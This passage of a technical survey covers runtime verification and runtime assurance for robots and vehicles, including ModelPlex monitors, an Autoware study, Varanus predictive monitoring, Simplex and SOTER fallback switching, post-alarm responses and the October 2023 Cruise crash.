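Model checking and runtime verification developed largely separately. *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest*, a 2014 position paper, called for a single technology that combines them. Desai, Dreossi and Seshia combined the two for a surveillance drone in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* (2017). They wrote the drone's high-level software in P, a language for programs that react to events, and ran a model checker on its 3,500 lines.

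This software moves the drone with a command called "goto". For the model check, Desai and colleagues assumed that the drone reaches the target of each command within a time t and never strays more than a distance ε from the straight line to it. The drone then stays inside a tube around that line, and the planner only has to choose tubes that don't touch an obstacle. In flight, a monitor checks the assumption as an STL formula:

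(inside the tube) U[0, t] (within ε of the target).

A fixed pair of values for t and ε would be too generous for short flights or too strict for long ones, so the researchers used regression on more than 1,000 trajectories to predict both values from the target's distance and direction. They then compared 50 trajectories around a tilted figure of eight with the predictions. Two violated the assumption, and a planner that relied on the predicted tube without a monitor would have been wrong about them.

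Within minutes, the model checker found that the software allowed the drone to take off with a low battery. Simulation had missed this because the simulator always started with a full battery. In simulated flights with the real autopilot firmware, the monitor detected the drone straying from its planned path and coming within half a metre of an obstacle.

Both premises were weaker here than in the ideal argument. The model checker may not have visited every state, so Desai and colleagues also call the process "systematic testing". They chose the monitored assumption by hand, and the software relied on other assumptions, such as the planner's assumption that houses and cars are static, which the tube monitor doesn't check. The group's later framework, *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), is for robots that depend on third-party or learned components.

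### Deriving the conditions from the proof

ModelPlex derives the conditions from the verified model by theorem proving, so an engineer doesn't have to guess them. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain it with a water tank. A controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. In the model, f must be at least −1 and at most (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. Until the next measurement, the level changes at the rate f. A theorem prover can show that the level in this model always stays between 0 and m.

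That proof is about every run of the model. For the monitor, Mitsch and Platzer ask whether at least one run of the model could lead from the previous measurement to the current one. They find the answer in three steps:

1. Write x for the old level and x⁺ for the new one, and likewise for the other variables. State as a conjecture that the model can turn the old values into the new ones.
2. Apply the prover's rules to the conjecture. The rules reduce the repeating program to a single cycle, replace each choice with the condition on it, and solve the equation for the water level.
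3. Collect the arithmetic that the prover can't prove. This is the monitor.

The proof attempt has to fail, because some pairs of measurements don't fit the model. The conditions left over are the ones that the real measurements must satisfy:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,

where t⁺ is the time since the last measurement. Take a tank that holds 10 litres, with 9 litres in it and a measurement every 2 s. The controller may choose an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4, the next reading should be 9.8 litres. A reading of 9.9 means that a valve or a sensor isn't behaving as the model assumes, although the tank hasn't overflowed.

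Monitoring the requirement x ≤ m would be simpler, but by the time it fails, the water has already overflowed. Monitoring the proof's invariant is no better, because the proof shows only that the controller preserves the invariant and doesn't show that it can restore the invariant once it is broken.

ModelPlex divides the checks among three monitors.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
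| Controller monitor | Before a command takes effect | The model's controller could have chosen this command |
| Model monitor | At the next measurement | The model can explain the change since the last measurement |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command takes effect | The system will stay safe until the next cycle, even if its physics differs from the model by a stated amount |

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the model monitor, the system has met the requirement at each measurement. But by the time a pair fails, the deviation may already have made the system unsafe. The prediction monitor is meant to address this problem, and it requires a limit on how far the real physics can depart from the model. Without that limit, no monitor could guarantee safety until the next measurement.

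In one simulation, a tank's controller ran every 2 s. At 4 s the controller chose too large an inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. At 12 s the controller chose a permitted flow, but a disturbance added a little extra water. The controller monitor could not detect this because nothing was wrong with the command. The model monitor detected the disturbance at 14 s, early enough for the tank to stay below its limit.

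An exact equation such as x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ would raise constant alarms on a real machine, so Mitsch and Platzer also show how to include sensor error, disturbances and clock drift in the model. These allowances delay detection. The warehouse robot's model requires t seconds of braking to reduce the speed by at least t m/s. If each speed reading is accurate to 0.02 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.04 m/s, so the monitor has to tolerate a measured shortfall of 0.04 m/s. Measurement error can also make the shortfall look 0.04 m/s smaller than it is, so the monitor is certain to raise an alarm only once the true shortfall exceeds 0.08 m/s. If the robot brakes at 0.8 m/s², the shortfall grows by 0.2 m/s every second and reaches that level after 0.4 s.

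Deriving such monitors takes little computing time. For a ground robot's collision avoidance, the theorem prover KeYmaera X took 23 s to produce a controller monitor, a formula with 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The robot only has to evaluate this formula. Model monitors were harder to derive because they include the physics, and at the time KeYmaera X had produced one only for the water tank. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the proofs to executable programs and tested the programs on commodity robot hardware.

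### Autoware on the streets of Shinjuku

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied this method by hand to a much larger system, the open-source self-driving software Autoware, which is built on ROS 2. The study covers the node that receives a planned path as a series of waypoints and calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow it.

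The usual equations for a car's motion contain sines and cosines of its heading, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii replaced them with a simpler model, adapted from earlier work on ground robots, in which the car stays at the origin and the waypoint moves towards it:

x′ = v(ky − 1),  y′ = −vkx,  v′ = a.

Here x is how far the waypoint is ahead of the car, y is how far it is to the left, v is the car's speed, a is its acceleration and k is the curvature of its path. On a straight path k is zero, so x shrinks at speed v and y stays the same.

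The model leaves out Autoware's formulas for steering and acceleration. Its controller may choose any k and a that meet these conditions:

- The waypoint lies close to the arc that the car is following, within a margin set by the position tolerance ε.
- The acceleration is between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s².
- The car is already in the target speed range or has enough distance left to reach it.

The proof therefore covers any controller that keeps to these conditions, however it calculates its commands.

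Ishii proved two properties in KeYmaera X. The safety property is that in every run of the model, the car stays near the arc and its speed is in the target range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The liveness property is that from any reachable state where the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings the car within ε of the waypoint at a speed in that range.

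For the second premise, Ishii changed Autoware to publish the waypoint and the car's state, and generated 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Each task ran in two simulators, a simple one based on the usual equations of motion and AWSIM, which uses a physics engine. A script then divided the recordings into windows. A new window began every 50 control steps and followed the car until it reached or passed the waypoint that it had been aiming for at the start. Depending on the tolerances, this gave about 2,700 windows from the simple simulator and 2,000 from AWSIM. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

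| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions and missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition and reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Failed the starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The second row stayed at zero for all 42 combinations of tolerances that Ishii tried. The proofs alone did not ensure this, because the liveness property guarantees only that a suitable sequence of accelerations exists, and Autoware could have chosen a different one.

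The third row contains cases in which an assumption failed but the car still reached its target. They are rare at these tolerances, but when Ishii widened the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s, the car still reached its target in 75% of the windows that broke a condition in the simple simulator and 57% of those in AWSIM. At that tolerance, if the car stopped whenever a condition broke, most of the stops would be unnecessary.

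With a position tolerance of 5 cm, the share in the first row fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. The monitor can thus also measure the software's accuracy, which Ishii puts at about 0.2–0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

The proof does not cover the windows that failed the starting condition, about a tenth of the total. The percentages also exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no logs because planning or control failed, so the proof covers a smaller share of all attempted driving than the percentage in the first row. AWSIM runs tended to fail when the path curved more tightly than a radius of 5 m, but the cause remains unclear.

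All of this checking took place offline and in simulation, although Ishii considers it light enough to run online. The model also contains no pedestrians or other vehicles, so a car could satisfy every condition while accurately following a planned path through a crowd.

### Using the model itself as the monitor

When a requirement concerns only the order of events, the monitor can follow the model directly. The tool Varanus (Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq, 2025) does this with models in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation that defines a system by the sequences of events it may perform. Varanus lists the model's states and transitions once. For each event from the robot, it then looks for a matching transition from the current state. If it finds one, it moves to the next state. Otherwise, it reports a failure.

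The example is a simulated rover that inspects five waypoints in a nuclear waste store. If radiation is low (green), the rover continues. If it is medium (orange) or high (red), the rover must return to the entrance (waypoint 0) and abort the mission. The trace "mission start, inspect 2, radiation green, move to 2" passes. The trace "mission start, inspect 2, radiation red, move to 2" fails at the last event, because the model then allows only a move to waypoint 0.

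A robot also produces events that aren't in the model, such as a camera restarting. Varanus treats these events as errors in strict mode, which is right if the model is meant to be complete, and ignores them in permissive mode. Luckcuck and colleagues used permissive mode because the rover's model includes only what is needed for its four requirements. They checked logged traces because connecting the monitor to the running rover was difficult.

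Engineers can model-check a CSP file before deployment and then check the robot's behaviour against the same file. *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (Luckcuck, 2020) points out that a separately written monitor could be inconsistent with the verified model. The paper applies an earlier version of Varanus to a remotely operated manipulator inside the JET fusion reactor. Writing the model from the safety documents also revealed a gap in the design.

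### Verdicts before the decisive event

A model can also help a monitor reach a verdict earlier. Predictive runtime verification uses the three standard verdicts but considers only the continuations of the trace that the model allows. The verdict is "satisfied" if all of them satisfy the property, "violated" if none does, and "not yet decided" otherwise.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) adds prediction to the rover in two stages. Varanus first checks whether the model allows the new event. If it doesn't, Varanus outputs "rejected" and prediction stops. If it does, a second program reaches one of the three verdicts by combining the model with the usual pair of automata, one for the property and one for its negation.

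"Rejected" and "violated" mean different things to an operator. If a rover drives on after a red reading, it has departed from its model, and the output is "rejected". If it turns back, it is following its model but can no longer complete the mission, so the output for the property "the mission is eventually completed" is "violated".

The table compares the event at which the predictive monitor reached its verdict with the later event that made the outcome explicit.

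| Run | Property | Verdict | Reached at event | Explicit at event | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mission | Mission completed | Satisfied | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Normal mission | All five waypoints visited | Satisfied | 17 | 25 | 8 |
| Red reading, then abort | Mission completed | Violated | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Red reading, then abort | Dangerous reading leads to abort | Satisfied | 10 | 11 | 1 |
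| Orange reading, then abort | Mission completed | Violated | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| Red reading, rover drives on | Mission completed | Rejected | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The largest gain is eight events, but little of it comes from prediction. An ordinary monitor confirms "eventually p" as soon as p is true, so it could also report full coverage when the rover visits the last waypoint. Ferrando and colleagues measure the gain relative to the end of the mission, which comes eight events after that visit.

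The gains of one and two events matter more, because an ordinary monitor would never reach those verdicts. No finite trace can refute "the mission is eventually completed" unless a model rules out every remaining way to complete it. "A dangerous reading eventually leads to an abort" has the same form as "every driving goal eventually gets a result", which is unmonitorable without a model or a deadline. A gain of two events can also save minutes. If the rover has to drive back to the entrance before it reports the abort, the operator may learn that much earlier that someone has to plan another inspection.

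In artificial traces, where one event fixed the outcome and a chain of forced events followed, the gain grew with the length of the chain, from 2 events for a chain of one to 21 for a chain of 20.

### When prediction misses a 20 ms cycle

On the rover's traces, monitoring took an average of 1.84 ms per event, of which Varanus took only 0.19 ms. A control program that repeats every 20 ms could therefore check ten events per cycle. For the coverage property, which needs larger automata, the average was 4.84 ms, so only four events would fit.

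Ferrando and colleagues also generated densely connected models, in which many transitions leave each state, and timed the monitor on a server.

| States in the model | Preparation | Time per event | 20 ms cycles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.3 ms | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1.8 s | 7.9 ms | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 s | 66 ms | 3.3 |
| 200 | 6.5 min | about 700 ms | 35 |

If one event arrives in every cycle, the 50-state model fits within the cycle but the 100-state model doesn't. Doubling the number of states from 50 to 100 multiplies the time by 8.4, so the time grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. At that rate, it would reach 20 ms at about 68 states. With 200 states and 50 events a second, the monitor would finish one or two events in the first second and have nearly 49 waiting. These times are also averages from a server, but whether the monitor fits within a control cycle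 depends on its worst-case time on the robot's own computer.

A slow predictor can still be useful for mission decisions. If the warehouse robot's task manager produces an event every few seconds, a verdict that arrives 0.7 s later is early enough for the robot to choose another box. The same delay is much too long for requirement B, because the robot travels about a metre in that time.

State explosion returns with predictive monitoring because the monitor has to compute what the model could do next. The ordinary monitor for requirement A has three states, however complicated the rest of the robot is. A predictive monitor needs a model of everything that could affect the outcome, and each component multiplies the number of states. The small model of the warehouse robot's task manager and arm had 15 combinations. Adding a gripper that is open or closed makes 30, adding a driving goal with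 three states makes 90, and adding a battery that is charged or low makes 180.

Real models are usually less densely connected than the artificial ones. The rover's model has to distinguish at least 32 sets of remaining waypoints, yet monitoring it took little time. With 20 waypoints, there would be more than a million such sets. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the monitoring time to their current software, and a faster program could replace the predictive part. But if the time grows with the cube of the number of states, a program eight times as fast can only handle a model twice as large in the same time. An engineer could also calculate the verdict for each state before deployment and store the verdicts in a table. Looking them up would shorten the time per event, but the table would still grow with the number of states.

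### Failures that the model leaves out

Prediction needs a stronger second premise than the argument at the start of this section. That argument requires only that the robot has followed the model so far, which the monitor checks. A predicted verdict also requires that the robot will keep following the model, which no monitor can check in advance. ModelPlex's prediction monitor limits this assumption to one control cycle and allows for a stated deviation, while Predictive Varanus applies it to the rest of the mission and allows no deviation.

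The monitor therefore can't predict a failure that the model leaves out, such as a broken wheel if the rover's model has no event for one. When the robot does something that the model doesn't allow, Varanus rejects the event when it happens but gives no advance warning, as in the last row of the rover's results. Other methods predict violations from data. For example, *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) estimates the probability of a violation from the trajectory so far.

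A failure that produces no event is harder to detect. Suppose a wheel jams while the rover is returning to the entrance after a red reading, leaving it stuck in the radiation. The rover sends no more events, so Varanus has nothing to reject, and its last verdict remains that the property "a dangerous reading leads to an abort" is satisfied.

The predictive monitor could give an even more misleading result for the warehouse robot. If the robot's model includes the assumption that Nav2 returns a result for every driving goal, then every future in the model satisfies "every driving goal eventually gets a result". The monitor would report "satisfied" before the robot had moved, and would still report it if Nav2 crashed. Checking the assumption requires a separate monitor with a deadline and a clock.

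## Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

An alarm prevents nothing by itself, so the engineer has to choose before deployment how the robot will respond. From least to most forceful, the robot can warn a person, refuse a command, slow down, stop, or hand over to a simpler, better-understood fallback controller. The choice depends first on how much time is left to act.

### How early the alarm must come

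A robot moving at speed v needs a distance

d = v·τ + v²/2b

to stop, where b is its braking and τ is the total delay between an event and the moment when the brakes act. From top speed, the warehouse robot's braking distance (v²/2b) is 1.125 m, and every tenth of a second of delay adds 15 cm. Suppose the robot is driving straight at someone who stands 2 m away when the delay begins, and it brakes to a halt.

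| Total delay τ (s) | Distance to stop (m) | Time until speed is 0.3 m/s (s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.275 | 1.3 | Meets requirement B, stops 72 cm short |
| 0.3 | 1.575 | 1.5 | Just meets requirement B, stops 42 cm short |
| 0.5 | 1.875 | 1.7 | Violates requirement B, stops 12 cm short |
| 0.8 | 2.325 | 2.0 | Violates requirement B, hits the person at 0.8 m/s |

Requirement B allows a delay of up to 0.3 s, while the robot can avoid a person who stands still with any delay below 0.58 s. If the delay is between those values, the robot misses its deadline but can still prevent a collision, so it should keep braking after the violation.

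The delay has two parts: the time until the alarm, and the response time r from the alarm to the brakes. To meet requirement B, the alarm must come no later than

1.5 − (1.5 − 0.3)/b − r

seconds after the person comes within 2 m. In the delay budget described earlier, sending the command takes 10 ms and the brakes need 40 ms to act, so r is 0.05 s and the alarm must come within 0.25 s. On the dusty floor, where b is 0.8 m/s², the result is −0.05 s. The alarm would have to come before the person did.

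All of this assumes the person stands still. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 2.56 m while the robot reacts, with a 0.1 s delay, and brakes to a stop. To avoid contact, the robot would have to react when that person is 3.84 m away. If the detector works reliably only up to 2 m, the robot's top speed has to drop to 0.86 m/s. Requirement B doesn't demand this, because it limits the robot's speed near people but doesn't rule out contact.

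### Warning, refusing, slowing and stopping

Warning a person suits problems that develop over hours or weeks, such as worn brakes, but it is too slow for requirement B. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 s on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected one at night, according to research summarised by the engineering firm Exponent in a crash analysis that the driverless-taxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. With a delay of 1.1 s, the warehouse robot needs 2.775 m to stop. A supervisor who first has to look at a screen will take longer than a driver. People also stop reacting to warnings that are often false.

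Refusing a command works when one message would cause the violation and doing nothing is safe, as with a driving goal in ROS 2. Monitors can also refuse commands many times a second. In the simulations in *Reactive Control Meets Runtime Verification* (Ulus and Belta, 2019), a robot's planner generated a set of velocity commands and predicted a short trajectory for each. Monitors discarded every command whose trajectory would come dangerously close to an obstacle or go the wrong way through a one-way area. The planner then chose the best remaining command, judged by speed, clearance and distance to the goal. If no command remained, the robot braked as hard as it could.

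That last resort works only if the predictions reach far enough ahead. If the warehouse robot's planner assumed constant speed, it would have to predict the robot's motion at least 0.85 s ahead, because the robot covers its 1.275 m stopping distance in that time. With a shorter prediction, the monitor could approve a command that leaves too little room to brake.

Refusals can also prevent a recovery. If the arm works loose during a drive, Paltrinieri and Ferrando's rule against new arm movements blocks the command to fold it again, so another program has to end the drive first. A refusal or a detour may be safe but leave the robot unable to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this by checking, before a vehicle carries out a high-level command, whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget without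 entering restricted areas.

Slowing down makes later delays less dangerous. From 0.3 m/s, the warehouse robot stops in 7.5 cm with a delay of 0.1 s and in 28.5 cm with a delay of 0.8 s. Slowing down suits uncertain situations, such as when a detector reports a person in every second frame. It doesn't help if the fault is in the software that should apply the speed limit, or if the robot is moving slowly towards a staircase.

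Stopping is a suitable response to a fault of unknown cause if the robot is harmless at rest. However, unneeded stops can also be dangerous. According to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Similarly, a warehouse robot that stops unexpectedly could be hit by a forklift behind it, or could block a fire exit.

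The right response also depends on what the robot can still do. Cruise ranked its taxis' faults in five levels. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift. At the second level, it finished its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and went back for repair. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, it had lost part of its main driving system, so it slowed gradually while steering out of places such as intersections. At the fifth, it had lost all of that system, so it braked quickly in its lane. Stopping in a traffic lane is more dangerous than pulling over, but it requires much less of a damaged car.

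### The Simplex design

Handing over to a fallback controller is the most forceful response, because it takes control away from the main software entirely. The standard design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Crenshaw, 2008). It combines a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify, a simple controller that they can, and a rule for switching between them. Engineers call the wider approach runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex, using it to restrict what a learned controller may do instead of trying to verify that controller completely.

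The design is sound only if the switch happens while the fallback controller can still keep the robot safe. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s one metre from a pallet hasn't hit anything, but it needs 1.125 m to brake, so no controller can stop it in time. The switching rule must therefore keep the robot within the set of recoverable states, which is smaller than the set of collision-free states. If the fallback controller brakes in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle, a state is recoverable when the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/2b, where v is the robot's speed and b is its braking deceleration.

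In SOTER, Desai and colleagues turned this condition into a programming framework for robots. A decision module checks the robot's state every Δ seconds and switches to the fallback controller if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the recoverable set within 2Δ. The look-ahead covers two periods because the next check may be almost one period away and the fallback controller may need up to another period to run. With Δ = 0.1 s, the warehouse robot would have to switch at 1.125 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.425 m from the pallet.

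Desai and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the recoverable set if it starts in a suitable state and the following conditions hold:

1. Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds and send their commands on the same topics.
2. From any recoverable state, the fallback controller keeps the robot in recoverable states forever.
3. Control returns to the capable controller only from a smaller "safer" set, from which no commands could make the robot unrecoverable within 2Δ.

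The proof covers the intervals between checks. While the fallback controller is in charge, the second condition keeps the robot recoverable. While the capable controller is in charge, the last check has established that no command it issues before the next check can make the robot unrecoverable. The proof depends only on the range of commands the capable controller can issue, not on its code, so an engineer can replace that controller with a neural network without repeating the proof.

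Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone with a map of fixed obstacles, no wind and position estimates they assumed were accurate. On a course through four points, the drone took 14 s with both controllers, compared with 10 s with the capable controller alone, which could cause collisions, and 24 s with the fallback controller alone. They also flew real drones, but ran their largest test in simulation, where the drone covered about 1,505 km in 104 hours. Fallback controllers averted 109 potential failures, and the capable controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

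The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback controller in time. This broke the first condition, so the theorem did not apply. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes. The default ROS 2 executor works in batches, which can delay a fallback controller in the same way.

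### A 2026 test on a wheeled robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a Simplex design on a delivery robot with the same top speed as the warehouse robot, 1.5 m/s. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path, as it would on a pavement. Its two fallback controllers were versions of a standard path-following algorithm, one designed for 1 m/s and the other for 1.5 m/s.

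The researchers did most of the computation before deployment. They divided path curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, a program calculated the combinations of sideways error and heading error from which a fallback controller would return to the path without exceeding the 1 m limit. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. During a drive, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead, predicts the robot's next state, and checks whether that state lies in the stored sets for all the relevant curvatures. Ignoring irrelevant curvatures enlarges the recoverable set, so the capable controller can keep driving for longer. Over 81,749 decisions, the module took an average of 0.028 ms per decision and at most 4.13 ms, out of a 50 ms control cycle.

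To test the switch, Jäger and colleagues reversed the capable controller's steering. In 4,000 runs simulated with the same equations as the proof, looking one control step (0.05 s) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m. The real robot behaved very differently. The table combines the results for three circular paths, with each fallback controller alone and both together.

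| Look-ahead (s) | Switches to a fallback controller | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The equations leave out wheel slip, limits on acceleration and the delay before the motors respond. With a look-ahead of 0.05 s, the module therefore switched too late for the fallback controller to recover the real robot, though it could have recovered the modelled one. The look-ahead of 0.75 s compensates for this, but it comes from trial and error, without a proof. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding the missing physics to the design-time analysis so that engineers can calculate the look-ahead.

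All three violations at 0.50 s occurred when both fallback controllers were available, and the researchers traced them to switching directly to the faster controller during a recovery. Either controller alone kept the robot within the limit. A second fallback controller can shorten recoveries, but it adds another switch that must happen in time.

The team also had a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, drive the robot on an outdoor track. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the fallback controllers took over three times in three runs, for at most 1.05 s, and the largest deviation was 0.41 m. These figures exclude switches caused by jumps in the path data at the start and end of each run. The runs show that the arrangement works with a learned controller, but three runs are too few to reveal rare failures.

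### When to return control

If the capable controller regains control as soon as the robot is recoverable, it may immediately trigger another alarm. The robot then alternates between two controllers, which wears out its motors and makes its movements hard for people to predict. SOTER's third condition guarantees that at least one period Δ passes between the capable controller's return and the next switch to the fallback. A larger Δ spaces the switches out but leaves the slower fallback controller in charge for longer.

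Jäger and colleagues return control to the capable controller when a weighted measure of the robot's position and heading errors falls below a limit. In simulation, lowering that limit by 10% or 20% had no consistent effect. The original limit already required the robot to come well inside the recoverable set before the switch back, and the distance between that limit and the set's boundary prevented rapid switching.

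A rule for returning control to the capable controller can be safe in SOTER's sense and still produce bad behaviour. Suppose the warehouse robot has stopped half a metre from a person and can accelerate at 1 m/s². In the next 0.2 s, the worst possible command would move it 2 cm and leave it needing another 2 cm to stop, so the rule allows the return. The capable controller then drives forward until the fallback controller brakes, and the cycle may repeat, moving the robot towards the person in short jerks until only centimetres remain. A better rule would return control only after nobody has been within 2.5 m for two seconds.

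The gap between the 2 m threshold for slowing down and the 2.5 m threshold for speeding up also absorbs measurement errors. Without it, a person standing almost exactly 2 m away could trigger repeated slow-downs. Each one delays the robot by at least 0.96 s compared with driving on at top speed, so five would lengthen a one-minute drive by at least 8%.

Some designs avoid a complete switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares Simplex with filters that change the capable controller's command only as much as safety requires. If the controller commands 1.2 m/s, for example, the filter might reduce this to 0.9 m/s. Jäger and colleagues object that such a filter can also turn on and off rapidly near the boundary, and that its calculations may not finish within a control cycle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, in which the fallback controller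 can pass limited information to the capable one so that fewer switches are necessary.

### Robots that can't simply stop

Cutting motor power is a reasonable emergency response for the warehouse robot if its brakes engage without power, but it causes a drone to crash. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the drone autopilot's responses in order of severity: do nothing, warn the operator, hold position, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. Termination turns off all controllers and sets the outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute, according to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*. Most of the milder responses depend on systems that may have failed. A drone that has lost its position estimate can't fly home, and one with a failed motor may be unable to hover.

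For a drone, the last useful moment may depend on battery charge instead of distance. One of SOTER's fallback controllers lands the drone when the battery runs low. The decision module switches to it when

charge − greatest possible use in 2Δ < charge needed to land.

If landing takes 8% of the battery and the drone could use 1% in 2Δ, the switch must happen before the charge falls below 9%. Desai and colleagues calculated the landing charge for the greatest height the drone could reach. This wastes some flying time at lower heights but makes the check simple. The capable controller takes over again only when the charge exceeds 85%, so the drone doesn't take off again after a brief recharge.

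A walking robot may have to take another step before it can stand still, and if the alarm cuts the power in mid-step, the robot falls. In a common simplified model, the body moves at a constant height h above the ground and the legs have no mass. To come to rest over its next foothold, the robot must place that foot v·√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is the body's forward speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a body 0.9 m above the ground moving at 1 m/s, this is 30 cm. The fallback controller must take over while there is still time to place the foot there.

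A robot that holds a load can be dangerous even after its wheels stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that interrupting a physical action halfway can create new risks. He recommends that engineers define approved ways to end each action, then test them by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments. For a warehouse robot whose gripper and arm need power to hold their position, the plan might look like this:

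| When the alarm comes | Planned response | Effect of cutting all power |
|---|---|---|
| Driving with a box | Brake and keep the gripper closed | The box falls |
| Arm inside a shelf | Hold the arm still and refuse driving goals | The arm sinks onto the shelf |
| Box half lifted from a high shelf | Put it back if the space below is clear; otherwise hold it | The box falls from a height |

A robot can't hold a box indefinitely, because the battery eventually runs out or the gripper overheats. The plan therefore also needs a time limit and a person to call.

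### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her forward about 6 m while trying to pull over. Pulling over was a planned response to a collision, but the software had misclassified this one.

According to Exponent's analysis in Cruise's filing, the pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 s before the taxi hit her. The taxi was travelling at about 30 km/h and its brakes needed time to respond, so a braking command any later than that could not have prevented contact. The taxi began to brake 0.25 s before contact. An earlier alarm would have had to use the first collision, in which another car hit the pedestrian 2.9 s before the taxi did, but the taxi's planning software did not account for the possibility of that collision. Exponent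 concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

The taxi came to rest 1.78 s after contact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software then chose between staying still and pulling out of traffic, based on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. It misclassified this impact as a side collision and chose to pull over, and the taxi reached 12 km/h with the pedestrian underneath.

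Exponent traced the movement to two errors. The software wrongly estimated the pedestrian's position and so placed the impact on the car's side. Its map also had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place. The taxi was already in that lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the software did not accept its position as a valid place to stop. A left-side camera captured the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

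A much simpler check, which compared wheel rotations and did not depend on finding the pedestrian or on the map, finally stopped the taxi. The left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and 5.8 s after the impact the accumulated difference triggered an immediate stop. The taxi came to rest at 8.8 s.

Cruise recalled all 950 units of the software and estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. It reported that, with the corrected software, the taxi would have stayed where it was. The US road-safety regulator closed its investigation, accepting that the recall addressed the defect and noting that Cruise had stopped operating (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025)).

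Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But to pull over safely, the software must locate everyone around and under the car, just after a collision has cast doubt on its perception. Staying still doesn't require this information. Moving unnecessarily is also a worse mistake than staying put unnecessarily, because it may crush somebody rather than just block a lane. The car should therefore move only if it has positive evidence that nobody is in the way or underneath.

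There is even less reason for the warehouse robot to move, since there is rarely fast traffic behind it. After any unexplained impact, it should brake, reject all driving goals and wait until a person has inspected it. That person needs a way to release the brakes and push the robot by hand, in case a wheel has stopped on someone's foot.

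## Monitoring learned perception and control

Every monitor described so far relies on predicates that an engineer can compute from robot data, such as "the arm is folded". Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers replace its planned picking movements with a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements. They now want to know during each pick whether the grasp is going wrong, but nobody has a formula for computing that from the robot's data.

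Many such policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put all red blocks in the top drawer". It returns a short plan of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out part of the chunk, and then the VLA plans again from new images.

LTL needs predicates and STL needs measured quantities. A 640 by 480 pixel colour image contains 921,600 numbers, but none of them measures the quality of a grasp. People may also disagree about whether a grasp fails when a finger touches the box off-centre, when the box tilts, or when it falls. Policies often retry and recover, so *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) calls any choice of a single moment of failure fundamentally arbitrary.

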